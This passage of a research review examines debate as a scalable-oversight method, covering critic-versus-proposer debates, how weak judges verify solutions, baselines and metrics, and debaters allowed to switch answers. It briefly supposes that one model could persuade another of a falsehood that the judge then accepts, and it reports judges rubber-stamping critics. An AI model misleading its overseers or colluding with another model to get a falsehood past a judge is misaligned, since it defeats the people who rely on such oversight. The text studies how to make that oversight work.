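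The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the improvement. When Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening, the judge gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time on the successful pairs. In training, later speeches might still teach the debaters something even if they don't change the verdict.

More computation doesn't explain the result either, at least on programming. Adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

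### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate works only if the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. The judge also has to check what the critic says instead of just repeating it.

They tested the first condition by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy but hardly changed after debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, since a critic helps less when the judge can find the mistakes on its own.

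Debate's advantage also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to check the solution itself. Removing those passages raised the smaller judge's score after consultancy by about eight points and reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues regard the 7.3-point figure as the more reliable estimate for that pair. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was only 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

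The evidence for the second condition comes from reading transcripts. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given target. The judge approved it after trying the examples that came with the task. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, and that the program accepted smaller targets. The judge worked this out for itself, tried a new case with three nodes and a target below 5, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

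The smaller gpt-oss judge, by contrast, wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic noticed that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote that the program treated zero as a special case, which it didn't, and approved it with 99% confidence. In the reviewed sample of correct verdicts, this judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of consultancies but in only 16% to 31% of debates. The three judges that benefited from debate checked at least 78% of the time in every format.

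A single model, Claude Opus, labelled the transcripts behind these percentages without a systematic human check. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed on the same two, so it is impossible to tell whether either condition would be enough alone or whether both simply reflect how capable the models are.

Some evidence also suggests that even a judge that benefits from debate mostly follows the critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err more often on harder questions, which would explain part of this gap. But the update describes the judge as probably just rubber-stamping the critic, which makes the second condition look less important than the first.

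### The choice of measure and baseline

The June update added competition mathematics and brought the number of comparisons to eight. Debate improved on consultancy in five of them. A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, because a judge can score higher by spreading its verdicts more evenly. For example, if half the solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of them and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, so it could score lower than debate even if debate did not help judges tell right solutions from wrong ones.

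Elasky and colleagues acknowledged the problem and calculated its size. On programming with the larger Qwen pair, two random judges with the observed acceptance rates would differ by about one point of macro-F1, while the measured difference was 14 points. Debate also raised plain accuracy in all five cases, by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the puzzles, 7.6 on programming, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics. Youden's J, which is the same h − f as before, also improved significantly in all five, so the improvement isn't just a product of macro-F1.

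A bigger concern is that, on mathematics, consultancy did worse for every pair than a baseline in which the judge looks at the solution without reading anyone's defence of it.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
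| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |

In the last row, debate beats consultancy by more than six points but does no better than showing the judge the solution, so the critic only made up for the harm done by the proposer's speeches. On the puzzles and on programming, debate beats both alternatives by a wide margin, so the critic must be giving the judge useful information.

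The same reader raised a more basic objection: a critic who may agree is no longer an adversary, so the format is closer to an elaborate grader. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format isn't adversarial. For training, they propose rewarding one side and penalising the other when the two disagree, rewarding neither when they agree on a right solution, and penalising both when they agree on a wrong one. This would give the critic less reason to agree than if it shared the proposer's reward, but they haven't tested it.

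### Why the results changed between February and May

The February experiments already included an agreeing critic, so having one does not by itself explain the better results in May. In the eight February comparisons with two solutions, debate did worse in six and made no difference in two. In the other eight, which had one solution and a critic, debate did worse in five, made no difference in two and did better in one.

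By May, Elasky and colleagues had also adopted stronger models and harder puzzles, replaced the programming tasks with ones whose tests they trusted more, and measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The judge's strength is probably an important part of the explanation. Qwen3-4B judged in both studies and gained nothing from debate in either, although its debaters were much larger in May. The judges that did benefit were all more capable.

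Elasky and colleagues say they dropped debates between two solutions because such debates gave the models no reason to engage with each other. If the judge marks each solution separately, a debater gains nothing by finding a flaw in the other's solution. In the 2018 game, only one debater can win, so two debaters with the same answer still have a reason to criticise each other. The February results therefore count against free choice with separate verdicts and a weak judge, but they provide little evidence about the version that Irving and colleagues proposed.

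### Letting debaters change their minds

Debaters in all of these experiments had to keep the position they started with. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with one that lets each model adopt the other's answer. Under the second rule, two models look for the source of their disagreement, discuss it, and decide after each turn whether to switch. If they agree, the discussion ends and the judge checks the answer they share. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time when the models could switch and 49.2% when they had to defend their first answers.

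It is fairly easy to see when switching should help. Suppose a share s of disagreements ends in agreement, and a share t of those agreements is on the right answer. When the models still disagree, the judge picks the right answer with probability q. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is

s·t + (1 − s)·q.

If nobody may switch, s is zero and the accuracy is q. Assuming q stays the same, switching helps exactly when t is greater than q, that is, when the models settle on the truth more often than the judge would pick it. The judge's accuracy was 49.2%, about the same as a coin toss, so the models didn't have to be very good at recognising the truth to improve on it. With a better judge, allowing switches could lower accuracy.

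This should not be read as support for concessions in competitive debate, for two reasons. First, Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which the models initially disagreed and one was right. This leaves out questions on which both start with the same mistake, where agreement is most dangerous. Second, they told the models to look for the truth together and assumed the models would generally do so. Under this rule, accuracy depends mostly on the models and very little on the judge, so if one model persuaded the other of a falsehood, the judge would probably accept it too.

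### What each comparison varies

None of these experiments isolates the effect of letting debaters choose their sides. The table shows what each one varies and what else differs between its two conditions.

| Comparison | What it varies | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), assigned and open consultancy | Whether the consultant's side matches its own answer | The model's own mistakes fall on harder questions |
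| Kenton and colleagues (2024), open consultancy and open debate | Whether the model has an opponent | The judge can question a consultant but not a debater |
| Elasky and Nakasako, consultancy and debate with two solutions | Whether the models answer each other | Very little |
| Elasky and colleagues, consultancy and debate with a critic | Whether a critic takes part | Debate uses more computation |
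| Jiang and colleagues, fixed and changeable answers | Whether a model may switch | The models try to agree instead of trying to win |

Only the first and last rows concern a rule about sides. The other three show what an opponent adds once the model has chosen its answer. Comparisons between studies are even less informative about these rules. Khan and colleagues found a large benefit from debate with assigned sides, while Elasky and Nakasako mostly found none with free choice. But Khan's judges couldn't read the story, and Elasky and Nakasako's could see the whole problem. Carro and colleagues assigned sides without hiding a source text, and debate helped one of their model judges and may have harmed another.

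A direct test would use the same questions, debaters and judge, and randomly decide whether the debaters choose their answers or are assigned them. Even then, higher accuracy under free choice could come entirely from the debaters. Suppose two debaters are each right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, their mistakes are independent, and the judge picks the right side in 70% of disputes. With assigned sides, the judge is right 70% of the time. With free choice, both debaters are right on 81% of questions and they disagree on 18%. A judge that accepts every shared answer would be right on 93.6% of questions (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7), even though it is no better at settling disputes.

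The baseline in this example is the 90% accuracy that one debater achieves alone, so the debate adds 3.6 percentage points. It would add nothing if the debaters always made the same mistakes.
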